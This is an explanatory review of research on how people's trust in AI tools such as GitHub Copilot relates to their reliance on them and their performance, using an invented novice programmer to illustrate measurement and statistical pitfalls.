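# How performance and trust affect each other when people use an AI tool repeatedly

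## Trust, reliance and performance as a loop

People who use an AI tool repeatedly form a view of how far they can count on it, and they revise that view as their work with it goes well or badly. Researchers call this view trust. They have studied it since at least the 1980s, first in people who supervised automatic machinery such as pumps and autopilots, and later in people who work with chatbots, coding assistants and programs that give medical advice. Much of this research starts from the idea that success with a tool raises people's trust in it, which changes how they use it and so how well they do next time.

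Ruth, an invented student in her first programming course, uses a coding assistant that proposes the next lines of code, which she can accept or ignore. She works in two twenty-minute sessions, and each new task opens only when her code for the last one has passed a set of tests. Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026) ran sessions of this kind with real novices in *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers*. Before the first session, Ruth rates her trust in the assistant at 6 out of 10. She accepts most of its proposals, most of them work, and she finishes four tasks. Afterwards she rates her trust at 7. In the second session, the assistant handles the tasks badly. Ruth accepts its proposals as readily as before, spends most of her time looking for errors in code she did not write, and finishes one task. She then rates her trust at 5.

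The standard account of what happened to Ruth goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Her trust affects how much she relies on the assistant, and her reliance affects how well she does. Accepting more suggestions helps when most of them are good and hurts when most are bad, so the habit that helped her in the first session hurt her in the second. Her performance then changes her trust, which affects how much she relies on the assistant in the next round.

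That last step works only if Ruth notices how she did. The tests give her outcome feedback, which is information about the right answer after she has made a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract and never reads the original gets almost no outcome feedback. Successes and failures may also affect trust unequally. When a failure tends to lower trust by more than a success raises it, researchers call this negativity bias.

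Because the process is a loop, small initial differences can grow. Lee and See point out that people seldom use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has no chance to rise. Someone slightly more trusting tries the system, sees it work and trusts it more. People who already trust a system highly check it less often, miss some of its faults and go on trusting it. The strength of these effects should depend on the kind of tool. Ruth sees the grey text whether or not she accepts it, so she can learn about her assistant without relying on it. An AI agent that rewrites a whole project by itself shows her much less of what it can do until she gives it the project. Lee and See draw the same contrast between a display that points out targets and a controller that runs a pump.

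Their framework is more than twenty years old, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that it covers only part of how people respond to today's chatbots, partly because an assistant with memory changes its behaviour in response to its user. If Ruth's assistant adapts to her between sessions, its accuracy for her also changes, partly because of how she has used it. This adds an arrow to the diagram, from her use of the assistant to its accuracy, but gives no reason to remove the others.

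### The terms, and how they come apart

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent (here, the tool) will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Ruth rates specific trust, which is trust in one particular tool at one time. In Lee and See's account, Ruth's beliefs about the assistant shape her attitude, the attitude shapes her intention to use it, and she acts on that intention if nothing gets in the way. Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to rely on something, or as the act of relying. If trust were the act of relying, it would affect reliance by definition, and no study could test whether it does.

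Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trust in AI. In their view, trust is a relation between people, who can show good will and honour commitments, whereas a person can only rely on software, as on a chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question, and that they evidently do. The loop requires only an attitude that people hold and can report separately from what they do, so the objection doesn't undermine it. Everett and colleagues also distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system seems ethical and sincere. Ruth's passed and failed tests are mainly relevant to trust in performance.

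Reliance is acting on a tool's output, which is how most research on AI advice uses the word. Older automation research calls acting on a system's advice or warning "compliance" and uses "reliance" for taking no action when the system gives none. Reliability is how often the tool is right on the task, while performance is how well the person and the tool do the task together. Self-confidence is the user's belief that they can do the task well without the tool.

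Trust, reliance, self-confidence, performance and the assistant's reliability can change separately. Suppose a friend tells Ruth horror stories about her coding assistant. She trusts it less, but with only twenty minutes left and tests that catch bad code, she may accept just as many of its suggestions. If she practises loops over the weekend, she becomes more confident and writes her own, though her opinion of the assistant hasn't changed. If the company switches to a weaker model overnight without Ruth knowing, the assistant becomes less reliable, but she starts the morning with the same trust and habits. After a bad night's sleep, she may finish fewer tasks even though her trust, her reliance and the assistant's accuracy are unchanged.

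The overnight swap also changes Ruth's calibration, which is the match between her trust and the tool's reliability. Overtrust is more trust than the tool's reliability warrants, and undertrust is less (Lee and See call this "distrust"). Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust separates better tools from worse ones. If the assistant went from being right half the time to nearly always, and Ruth's rating rose only from 6 to 7, her resolution would be poor. Comparing a rating of 7 with a success rate of 70% is a separate problem.

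*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites earlier work for the point that appropriate trust depends on the person's own chance of being right as well as the AI's. Even perfect calibration to the assistant's accuracy would therefore not be enough to tell Ruth when to rely on it. Suppose she has to use either her own answer or the assistant's, and cannot tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, she would do better to follow it if she would be right 60% of the time alone, but not if she would be right 95% of the time. So a person can judge the tool correctly and still rely on it too much or too little because they misjudge their own ability.

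### Which trust should respond to experience

Ruth gave the assistant a 6 before she had used it, so her rating must have come from something other than experience with it. In a review also titled *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 101 papers containing 127 studies and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use, such as how much is at stake or how busy the person is. Learned trust is what a person has concluded about a particular system.

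Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, use a later version of this scheme that divides learned trust in two. Initial learned trust is based on what a person knows before first using a tool, for example from reviews or a training video. Dynamic learned trust develops from it during use. In their account, new information changes learned trust more the further it is from what the person expected. If Ruth already thinks an assistant is excellent, its tenth correct suggestion should barely change her trust in it.

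Only learned trust should follow the tool's record. Twenty minutes with one assistant gives Ruth evidence about that assistant but very little about machines in general, so she has little reason to change her general tendency to trust them. Situational trust changes from day to day, but it follows the situation. If her grade depends on the next session, she may become warier of an assistant that has done nothing wrong. The layers are not completely separate over long periods, since Miller and colleagues trace the general tendency partly to a person's whole history with technology, and each tool adds a little to that history.

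A single rating mixes all three, which makes it hard for researchers to interpret. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, following Hoff and Bashir, note in *Do you still trust me?* (2020) that the general tendency influences trust most before a person has used the system. Ruth's first rating of 6 may therefore reflect her general tendency more than the assistant's qualities, and the change from 6 to 7 is better evidence of learning than either rating alone.

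### Measuring trust and reliance

Since trust is an attitude, the direct way to measure it is to ask. One of the oldest scales comes from Bonnie Muir's research on automation in the 1980s. In the version that Gardella and colleagues adapted for a coding assistant, users answer from 0 to 10 on four points:

- competence: how confident they are that the assistant will help them solve problems with code
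- predictability: whether it will behave predictably
- dependability: whether it will help them avoid errors and bugs
- faith: whether it will help them with future programming for work or school

A fifth question asks how trustworthy users think the assistant is overall. The faith question differs from the others because it asks about work the user has not yet tried. It also comes fairly close to asking whether users intend to keep using the assistant, and Lee and See treat intention as a step beyond trust.

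The most widely used scale is the Trust in Automation Scale, which has twelve items ranging from "The system is deceptive" (scored in reverse) to "The system is reliable". McGrath, Lack and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), note that answering twelve questions interrupts the work and may affect how people use the system, so researchers usually wait until the end of a task or block to ask them. This makes it harder to track changes in trust, so McGrath and colleagues built a three-item version for repeated use. Many experimenters ask only one question.

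Measures of reliance look at what people do. With a coding assistant, researchers can count how often a user accepts a suggestion through the tool's built-in features; this is the compliance count, and it misses suggestions that the user reads and retypes by hand. For advice on a question with a definite answer, the usual procedure has the person answer first, see the AI's answer and then answer again. Where the answers are categories, such as "benign" or "malignant", researchers work out how often people switch to the AI's answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. Where the answers are numbers, they use the weight of advice:

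weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |AI's answer − first answer|

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* illustrates the weight of advice with an example. A person guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. They moved 50 km out of a possible 100, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A score of 0 would mean that they ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it fully.

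The formula is undefined when the first answer already equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Researchers drop these cases, as in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. The absolute values also remove direction, so a person who moved away from the advice, from 400 km to 350 km, would also score 0.5. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* keeps the plus and minus signs, so this person scores −0.5. Neither version accounts for the quality of the advice. Adopting the advice fully gives a score of 1, which is sensible when the AI is right and harmful when it is wrong.

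Ruth accepted code under time pressure that she might not have accepted with more time, so such behaviour is not necessarily a more accurate measure of trust than a questionnaire. A researcher who infers trust from her acceptances assumes the first link of the loop, that trust leads to reliance, before testing it.

### Comparing people and following one person

Suppose that a classmate, Tom, goes through the same two sessions. Ruth's trust is 6 before the first session and 7 before the second, and she accepts 20 suggestions each time. Tom's trust is 2 and then 3, and he accepts 10 each time. Both trust the assistant more before the second session, but neither accepts more suggestions. A chart of all four sessions would still show acceptances rising with trust, because Ruth is higher than Tom on both, and a researcher might mistake this for evidence that trust increases reliance.

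The chart shows a between-person effect: people who trust more than others also accept more than others. The loop is a claim about a within-person effect. It predicts that if Ruth's trust rises, she will rely on the assistant more. The two effects can run in opposite directions, as *A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data* (Raymaekers, Luyckx and Moons, 2020) illustrates with exercise and cardiac arrest. People who exercise more have a lower risk of cardiac arrest than people who exercise less, but any given person's risk is higher on a day when they exercise more than they are used to.

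To separate the effects, researchers need several ratings from each person. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) does it by subtraction:

within-person trust = trust on this occasion − the same person's average trust

Subtracting each student's average (6.5 for Ruth and 2.5 for Tom) gives both of them −0.5 before the first session and +0.5 before the second. This removes the large gap between the two students, along with anything else constant about them, including their general tendency to trust machines.

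Trust has to come before the reliance it is supposed to affect, and performance before the trust it is supposed to change, so measuring everything once, at the end of a study, cannot show which direction the influence runs. Raymaekers and colleagues add that an analysis should control for each variable's earlier level, since trust today resembles trust yesterday regardless of what happened in between.

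Subtracting averages does not remove the effects of causes that change from one session to the next. If Ruth gets easy tasks in one session, she will finish more of them and the assistant will make fewer mistakes, so her score and her trust will rise together even if she never thinks about her score. The surest remedy is an experiment in which the researcher randomly assigns task difficulty or the assistant's error rate.

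## Trust before and after a work session

Gardella and colleagues studied 27 novice programmers working with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, none of whom were assigned a faulty version. They measured trust, acceptances of Copilot's suggestions and scores, in the order in which the loop between trust and performance is supposed to run. Few studies of an AI tool cover all three links of that loop in the same people.

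The paper dates from April 2026, but its data come from seventeen students at the University of Virginia in spring 2023 and ten at Virginia State University in spring 2024, each group using the version of Copilot then current. *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (2023) found that Copilot produced fully correct code for only 46.3% of test problems, up from 28.7% for an earlier version. A current assistant would probably solve everything in the experiment by itself, so the results describe how people respond to an assistant that often fails.

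Only three of the students had used a coding assistant before. The students watched training videos on how Copilot works and on its risks and benefits, then did four 20-minute sessions, two with Copilot and two with ordinary autocomplete. Each session had up to eight short Python problems. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and problem sets across students. They told students to use Copilot as much or as little as they liked, and paid a bonus to the top two scorers at each site, so that ignoring good suggestions or following bad ones could hurt a student's chance of a bonus.

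Students filled in the trust questionnaire before and after each Copilot session, so each student rated their trust four times. The trust score leaves out the fifth question, on overall trustworthiness. It combines the answers to the other four questions, giving more weight to those that best reflected what the four had in common.

### Trust, acceptances and scores

Students who trusted Copilot more before a session did not accept more of its suggestions during the session. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1% fewer acceptances, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) ran from 10% fewer to 8% more. When the researchers left out two students who had an unusually strong influence on the result, the estimate changed to 1% more acceptances.

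This is weak evidence that there is no link. At the ends of that interval, a student three points higher in trust than another would have about a quarter more acceptances, or about a quarter fewer. Gardella and colleagues call the result inconclusive and note that earlier studies of automation mostly found a small positive link. Their regression accounts for the similarity between a student's two sessions, but it does not separate differences between students from changes within one student, so it has the same problem as the chart of Ruth and Tom.

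Such comparisons can be misleading. Students at Virginia State rated their trust more than a point higher than students at Virginia, and accepted 58% fewer suggestions. This isn't good evidence that trust makes people accept less code, because the later group had a different version of Copilot with a chat window. The compliance count included clicks on the chat's copy and insert buttons but missed any code that a student read there and typed out.

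The tests better explain the lack of a link. A student who doubted a suggestion could accept it, run the tests and delete it if it failed, within seconds. Even someone with very little trust in Copilot could sensibly accept and test suggestions this way throughout the session. Gardella and colleagues favour this explanation and cite a study of ten developers who kept only about half of the code they first accepted.

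Students accepted an average of about 19 suggestions per session, with a range from 1 to 69. Each additional acceptance was associated with a score about 2% higher (interval 1% to 3%). These increases compound, so about 35 more acceptances would correspond to a doubled score. Some students scored well with few acceptances.

The direction of this influence is less clear. Finishing a task opens the next one, which brings new suggestions, so a student who finishes five tasks has had more to accept than one who is stuck on the first. Part of the 2% may therefore come from higher scores leading to more acceptances. Skill could also raise both scores and acceptances. *The Widening Gap* (2024) studied novices solving programming problems with generative AI and found that students with better grades and more belief in their own ability tended to use the tools to reach a solution faster, while others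 struggled.

Kazemitabaar (2023) avoids the problem of skill with a controlled experiment on 69 learners aged 10 to 17, half of whom had access to OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes code from plain-language descriptions. Those with access completed 1.15 times as many of the code-writing tasks and scored 1.8 times as high. So AI help of that period improved novices' results. But the experiment compared having the tool with not having it, which is a much bigger difference than that between accepting 19 suggestions and accepting 20.

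### How far a session moved trust

Trust after a session rose with the number of tasks the student had finished. The regression gives this equation, on the 0 to 10 trust scale:

change in trust = −0.46 + 0.17 × tasks finished

| Tasks finished | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.46 |
| 2 | −0.12 |
| 3 | +0.05 |
| 8 | +0.90 |

Trust stays the same when the two terms cancel, at 0.46 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.7 tasks, so a student had to finish at least three for trust to rise. Because the median score was two, the equation gives a small loss of trust in at least half of the sessions, even though the tool was supposed to be good at this kind of problem.

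One possible reason that trust fell among students who finished two tasks is that they had expected to finish more. They gave their first rating after watching videos about what Copilot could do, which may have led them to expect to solve the problems quickly. If so, finishing two in twenty minutes would have disappointed them. This is a guess, because the study did not ask about expectations.

The break-even point is also uncertain. The interval for the −0.46 runs from −0.88 to −0.03, so with the slope held at 0.17, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 5 tasks. The slope is more robust. Its interval runs from 0.07 to 0.26, and it stayed significant when the researchers took a simple average of the trust questions or split scores into high and low.

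The equation predicts small changes in trust: a gain of 0.22 points after four finished tasks and a loss of 0.29 after one. Ruth's trust rose by one point and fell by two in those cases. The paper's discussion section puts the effect at less than 1% of the trust scale per task, but 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10 is 1.7%. The predicted gap between the worst possible session and the best is 1.36 points. Gardella and colleagues suggest that trust adjusts slowly, so some of the effect of a good first session may not have appeared until later.

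With all three estimates in hand, it is possible to follow one extra point of trust around the loop. Take the most favourable end of each interval. The extra point brings 8% more acceptances, or about 1.5 on an average of 19. At 3% each, those raise a score of two tasks by less than a tenth of a task. At 0.26 points per task, that adds between two and three hundredths of a point to the student's trust after the session. Lee and See's worry that small initial differences in trust will feed on themselves therefore finds no support here, at least over a single session with quick tests and cheap mistakes. (A loop that runs through typed or copied code, which the compliance count missed, could be stronger.)

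### Whether the score caused the change

Students rated their trust after the tests and an on-screen countdown had made clear how many tasks they had finished, so the timing is consistent with performance affecting trust. The tests made trust nearly irrelevant to whether students accepted a suggestion, but they also made it easy for results to affect trust. If students had waited a week for a grade, their scores might have had less effect on their trust, and their trust might have had more effect on whether they accepted suggestions.

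The stability of the ratings also supports the causal interpretation. Students did not use Copilot between the end of the first Copilot session and the start of the second. Some went straight from one to the other, and others did one or two sessions alone in between. Average trust did not change significantly over this gap, and the correlation between the two ratings was .93, so students kept almost the same order from most to least trusting. If the correlation had been .5, much of the change in trust during a session could have been random variation from answering the same questions twice, but a correlation of .93 leaves little such variation. However, some students answered the two questionnaires within minutes of each other and may have remembered their earlier answers.

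The scores still partly reflect skill, since better programmers finish more tasks. They may also get more out of an assistant, because they know what to ask for and can spot the lines that need fixing. A skilled student might therefore come to trust Copilot more even if she never saw her score.

The regression also does not adjust for how much each student trusted Copilot before the session, although Raymaekers and colleagues recommend that kind of adjustment. It predicts ratings before the session from the student's site alone, and ratings after it from the site and the score. If strong students trusted Copilot more from the start and nobody's trust changed, strong students would still give higher ratings after the session than weak students, and the equation could attribute some of that difference to their scores. The method accounts for the similarity between one person's ratings, which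 should reduce the problem, but a model of each student's own change would have been more convincing. The equation is best read as a description of the average student, so Ruth shouldn't use it to predict her next rating.

Students may also have reacted to the quality of Copilot's code. Good code would raise both score and trust, like the easy tasks in Ruth's case. In another Copilot study, *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 advanced students before and after a lecture on Copilot, and again after a ten-day project in which each student used it to add a feature to a large existing program. Of the 28 students who said their trust had risen during the project, 57% mentioned correct code. Of the 26 who said it had fallen, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and the same proportion said Copilot needed a competent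 programmer to do part of the job. People's explanations of their own feelings are not always right, but these fit the idea that users judge the tool by its output more than by how the work turned out.

The same survey suggests that people's answers about whether their trust has changed may be unreliable. After the lecture, 49.3% of the students said their trust had risen and 16.9% said it had fallen. Yet average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.08 on a five-point scale, which was not a significant change. Students' sense that they knew how Copilot would behave rose sharply, from 2.59 to 3.58. They had just heard an explanation of how language models work, so some may have reported better understanding as greater trust.

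### Doing better than the user would alone

Researchers had linked joint performance to later trust before coding assistants existed. Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, studied people who screened X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid. They separated dispositional trust from trust based on experience with the aid. As Gardella and colleagues report, Merritt and Ilgen found that people who did better with the aid trusted it more afterwards, as in the Copilot study. They also found that people who trusted the aid more followed its advice more, which the Copilot study did not find.

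The difference in tasks may explain this. A luggage screener has to decide about a bag before finding out whether the decision was right, while a student in the Copilot experiment could test the code before deciding whether to keep it. Trust affects the decision more in the luggage task because the screener is less certain of the answer. But the studies also differ in their tools, participants and measures, and were done at least fifteen years apart, so the tests are only the most obvious possible explanation.

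A person can perform well with a tool and still have done better without it. For example, a student might finish four tasks with Copilot but would have finished five alone. Maier, Menold and McComb (2022) studied this comparison directly in *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*. They gave 45 people $5 each to invest in a simulated stock market over 30 turns. On each turn, participants could put money into four stocks or give some or all of it to an AI to invest. After each turn, participants saw both their own return and the AI's.

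Maier and colleagues call the share of money that participants gave to the AI "trust". In this report, it counts as reliance because it is something people do. One advantage of this measure is that participants had money at stake, since they could earn up to $5 more if they ended with a profit. But a person might give the AI more money out of boredom, or to spread the risk, without trusting it more.

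When the AI's return beat the person's by ten percentage points, the person raised the AI's share by an average of about three percentage points on the next turn. This relationship was statistically clear but explained under 4% of the variation, partly because people changed the share on only about a third of turns. On the turns when they did change it, the gap between the two returns explained nearly 14% of the variation, while the AI's return alone explained about 5% and the person's own return about 2%.

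People seem to have asked whether the AI was doing better than they were, more than whether it was doing well. This matters for the Copilot equation because it has no term for how the student would have done alone. Gardella and colleagues could have made this comparison, since their students also did two sessions without Copilot, but the trust analysis used only the sessions with it. Two students with a score of three might have good reason to revise their trust in opposite directions if one usually finishes one task alone and the other usually finishes five.

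Some of the relationship reported in the investment study, however, must come from the study's design. To make sure people had reasons to change their minds, the researchers set the AI's chance of doing worse than the person equal to the share of money the person had given it. Someone who had given the AI 90% had a 90% chance of seeing it lose, and on the next turn could raise its share by only 10 points but cut it by up to 90. For someone who had given it 10%, the odds and limits were reversed. Even a person who chose shares at random and ignored the results would therefore tend to cut the AI's share after it lost and raise it after it won.

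It is hard to tell how much. Maier and colleagues compared their participants with a simulated investor who chose at random, but not for the percentages above. After turns in which participants had beaten the AI, they raised its share less often than the random investor did, as expected if they were paying attention. But they changed the share less often than the random investor after every kind of turn, so some of that difference may be reluctance to change anything.

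### Regression to the mean and missing control groups

Trust rose much more in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (Kim and Park, 2025) than in the Copilot sessions. Kim and Park asked 45 people with at least five years' driving experience to rate their trust in an AI driving assistant built on GPT-4. The drivers next looked at images and videos of three emergencies, including a truck blocking a snowy road, and wrote down what was happening and what they would do. They then read the AI's answers for the same scenes and rated their trust again. The average rating rose from 50.70 to 59.97, an increase of 9.27 points with an interval from about 5.5 to 13.

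Nobody drove with the assistant or found out whether its advice would have prevented a crash, so there was no outcome feedback. The drivers could see that the AI described the scenes sensibly and recommended things like slowing down and switching on the hazard lights. Two experts judged its descriptions to be close to the drivers' own, rating their similarity at 4.2 out of 5. The drivers may have come to trust the assistant because it agreed with them, which is reasonable up to a point but different from trusting a tool because it has worked.

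Kim and Park report that drivers who trusted the system more at the start gained more confidence. They base this on a correlation of .61 between the first and second ratings, which only means that drivers who started higher tended to finish higher. Whether they gained more depends on a statistical effect called regression to the mean.

Any trust rating depends partly on chance. Suppose Ruth's trust in her assistant is usually about 6, but one morning she is in a very good mood and writes 8. If she answers again the next day, she will probably give a lower number, even though the assistant has done nothing in between. Someone who wrote 4 on a bad morning will probably give a higher one. People with extreme first ratings therefore tend to give second ratings closer to the average, and this shift is larger when the correlation between the two ratings is weaker.

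The published figures make it possible to work this out for the drivers. The spread of the ratings (their standard deviation) was 12.18 at first and 15.16 afterwards. The best prediction of a driver's second rating starts from the second average and adds a fraction of the driver's original distance from the first average:

fraction = correlation × second spread ÷ first spread = 0.61 × 15.16 ÷ 12.18 ≈ 0.76

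A driver who began 12 points above average should end about 9 points above it. Since the average rose by 9.3 points, this driver would gain about 6 points. A driver who began 12 points below average would gain about 12 points. Initially trusting drivers gained less, the opposite of what Kim and Park concluded. It would be just as wrong to conclude that using the system persuaded the sceptics, since much of the difference could be chance variation in the first rating.

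In the Copilot study, the same effect should be slight. With a correlation of .93 and an equal spread in both sessions, a student who began two points above average would drop by about 0.14 points. That is close to the fall the trust equation gives for a score of two, so it could matter in a study that followed only the most trusting students. It would not change the average for the whole group, because falls at the top and rises at the bottom cancel out.

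Chance errors in the ratings cancel out for the drivers too, so regression to the mean cannot explain why the average of all 45 rose, but other things could. The drivers first rated the system before they had seen it do anything, and people may give cautious answers about something unfamiliar. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their ratings to match. Kim and Park had no control group, such as drivers who rated their trust twice but read no AI answers in between, or who read bad ones, so nobody can tell how much of the 9-point rise was due to the assistant's answers.

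Some before-and-after comparisons have simpler faults, such as mismatched ratings or small samples. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust at 3.57 before using a chatbot and 3.85 afterwards, which the paper takes as a sign that using the chatbot raised trust. But the first rating was of automation in general and the second was of that particular chatbot. People who dislike automated phone menus but find this chatbot pleasant could produce the whole increase without changing their minds. *SRLAgent* (2025) found a similar rise in trust in AI, from 4.66 to 4.91, among 16 students who used an AI study assistant, but with so few people, chance could easily have produced the rise.

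Comparing only final trust ratings can mislead, even in a study with a control group. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested a visual display meant to help people predict the behavior of a chatbot they were designing. At the end, trust differed significantly between people who had the display and those who did not (p = .042). But the groups had already differed slightly at the start, and the changes in each person's trust did not differ significantly between groups (p = .437).

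*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), a report from the US research organisation Institute for Defense Analyses, comes closer to the experiment that the Copilot study lacks. Porter and Fealing asked 294 people to sort bullets from empty casings in an online game, with an automated aid called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for a randomly chosen half of the participants and 60% of the time for the other half. Participants rated their trust before starting, after a first stage in which they decided case by case whether to use Helper, and after a second stage in which they had to either give Helper four cases at once or do all four themselves.

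During the first stage, trust fell among people with the poor Helper. It did not change significantly among people with the good Helper, which was right 90% of the time, perhaps because they had expected about that level of accuracy. The Helpers were assigned at random, so differences in people's skill are unlikely to explain this result, which is better evidence than the Copilot scores that a tool's performance affects trust. The evidence is not perfect, because 120 of the 419 people who started the game quit before the end, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

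During the second stage, trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. The Helper's errors probably did not cause the fall, since the group with the poor Helper saw many more errors and lost no more trust. A researcher who had tested only the good Helper might have blamed its occasional errors for the drop in trust after a few minutes of use. The second stage also had larger penalties for mistakes and gave people no chance to change their minds within a block of four. Porter and Fealing suggest running the first stage again afterwards to find out whether this loss of control caused the fall.

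## Whether trust changes reliance and later performance

The novices who trusted Copilot more did not accept more of its suggestions, and many older studies of automation found similar results. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both trust in an automated system and reliance on it. The average correlation across people was low, so people who trusted a system more did not necessarily rely on it more. The paper also reviews experiments that varied the system's reliability, in which higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised reliance. Improving a tool therefore seems to change people's opinion of it more than their behavior.

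Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also reviews research on trust and reliance, and lists the individual correlations. Patton found 14 articles on trust and reliance in general, four that varied workload and six that varied reliability. Articles in the last two groups seldom reported a correlation, so the average correlation comes from the general group. It is given as .15 in the results and .13 in the discussion. At either value, differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in reliance.

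The 25 correlations range from −.23 to .71, and eight are negative. The .71 comes from a study of six people, where chance could easily produce a correlation that high. In the largest sample, of 360 people, the correlations were .30 and .09 for two versions of a system.

Trust may affect reliance more than a weak correlation suggests. One person's trust rating of 7 may express the same opinion as another's 5, which can make the correlation look weaker than it is. People also rely on tools for reasons other than trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems reason shallowly, invent things and are bad at mathematics, but still relied on them heavily, apparently because asking a machine is socially easier than asking an expert.

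Workload can also affect whether people rely on automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators do four simulated aviation tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust machines nor their trust in this system predicted how long they left the automation on. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of trust, but busy pilots may well accept help from a system they doubt.

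Trust may affect how closely people check a tool more than whether they use it. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation and got −.31, meaning that people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. This link is stronger than the one between trust and reliance, but it comes from samples of just 35 and 6 people. If it holds for coding assistants, Ruth could accept the same 20 suggestions at any level of trust but read them less carefully when her trust is high, and the compliance count would not show the difference.

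### Trust compared with self-confidence

A person who could do a job by hand has to compare the machine with themselves when deciding whether to rely on it. Lee (1992) studied this comparison in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, using four experiments in which people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave its three controllers on automatic or take over manually, and they repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

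In the second experiment, Lee predicted each operator's use of the controllers from their trust, their self-confidence and their individual bias, a standing preference for automatic or manual control. This model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. Lee replicated the result in a third experiment with different faults in the plant, and found that the biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

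These figures look impossible to square with Patton's 2%. Patton's list even includes three correlations from another 1992 paper, by Lee and his supervisor Moray, and all three are slightly negative. But Patton's figure compares many people with one another, while Lee's model follows each person over time. Suppose Ruth and Tom take summer jobs at such a plant, and both follow this invented rule:

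time on automatic = 50% + 10% × (trust − self-confidence)

| | Trust | Self-confidence | Time on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth on Monday | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Tom on Monday | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Ruth on Tuesday, after a fault | 6 | 8 | 30% |
| Tom on Tuesday, after a fault | 2 | 4 | 30% |

A researcher who compared the two people on either day would conclude that trust is unrelated to reliance, because Ruth trusts the controllers far more but uses them exactly as much. A researcher who followed either person from Monday to Tuesday would see trust fall by two points and use fall by 20 points. Trust strongly affects reliance in this example, but comparing people hides the effect because they also differ in self-confidence.

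Lee's percentages, including the 86.5%, reflect more than the effect of trust on reliance. The individual biases account for stable differences between operators, which are what make Patton's correlations so low. Time-series models like Lee's also normally use a person's recent behaviour to predict their current behaviour, and someone who ran a pump on automatic a minute ago will probably still be doing so.

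Patton tested the role of self-confidence in an experiment with about 150 students. They sent off delivery trucks as the trucks filled up, while also matching package codes. Twice, they could choose whether to have an automated alert tell them when a truck was full. Students who never used the alert trusted it less than those who used it once or twice, but those who used it twice trusted it no more than those who used it once. Students' confidence in doing the truck task themselves differed across all three groups. It was highest among those who never used the alert and lowest among those who used it twice.

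Patton asked for the ratings after each chosen block, to avoid putting the idea of trust in students' heads before they decided. But by then, students who had switched the alert on had just seen more of its work, so using it may have caused some of the difference in trust. The experiment also suggests that self-confidence is a poor guide to skill. When the package task got harder, students' accuracy on the truck task fell from 63% to 57%, but their confidence in that task did not change significantly.

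*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* gives the clearest within-person estimate among recent studies of AI. Fifty-six students each judged an AI's answers to questions about seven videos. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4, then chose whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but check its work, or delegate fully. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. A student with a 10% chance of delegating fully at their average trust would have about a 62% chance when their trust was one point higher.

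The link was also strong between people, with those who had higher average trust choosing to delegate more. One likely reason for the strong link is that students gave the two answers one after the other and the choice had no consequences. The choice therefore measured intention, which Lee and See consider closer to trust than behaviour is. Even when students gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they kept some control 79% of the time, mostly by choosing to check the AI's work.

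### When more reliance means better answers

Suppose trust does increase reliance. Whether this improves performance depends on which advice people follow. On a yes-or-no question where the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the person can only switch or stay (with numerical answers, people can also overshoot the advice or move away from it). Their accuracy on these questions is:

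accuracy = a × r1 + (1 − a) × (1 − r2)

Here a is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, r1 is how often the person follows right advice, and r2 is how often they follow wrong advice. The first term counts the cases where the person switches to a right answer, and the second those where they keep one. If the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, three ways of using it give these results:

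| Follows right advice (r1) | Follows wrong advice (r2) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 54% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 80% | 30% | 77% |

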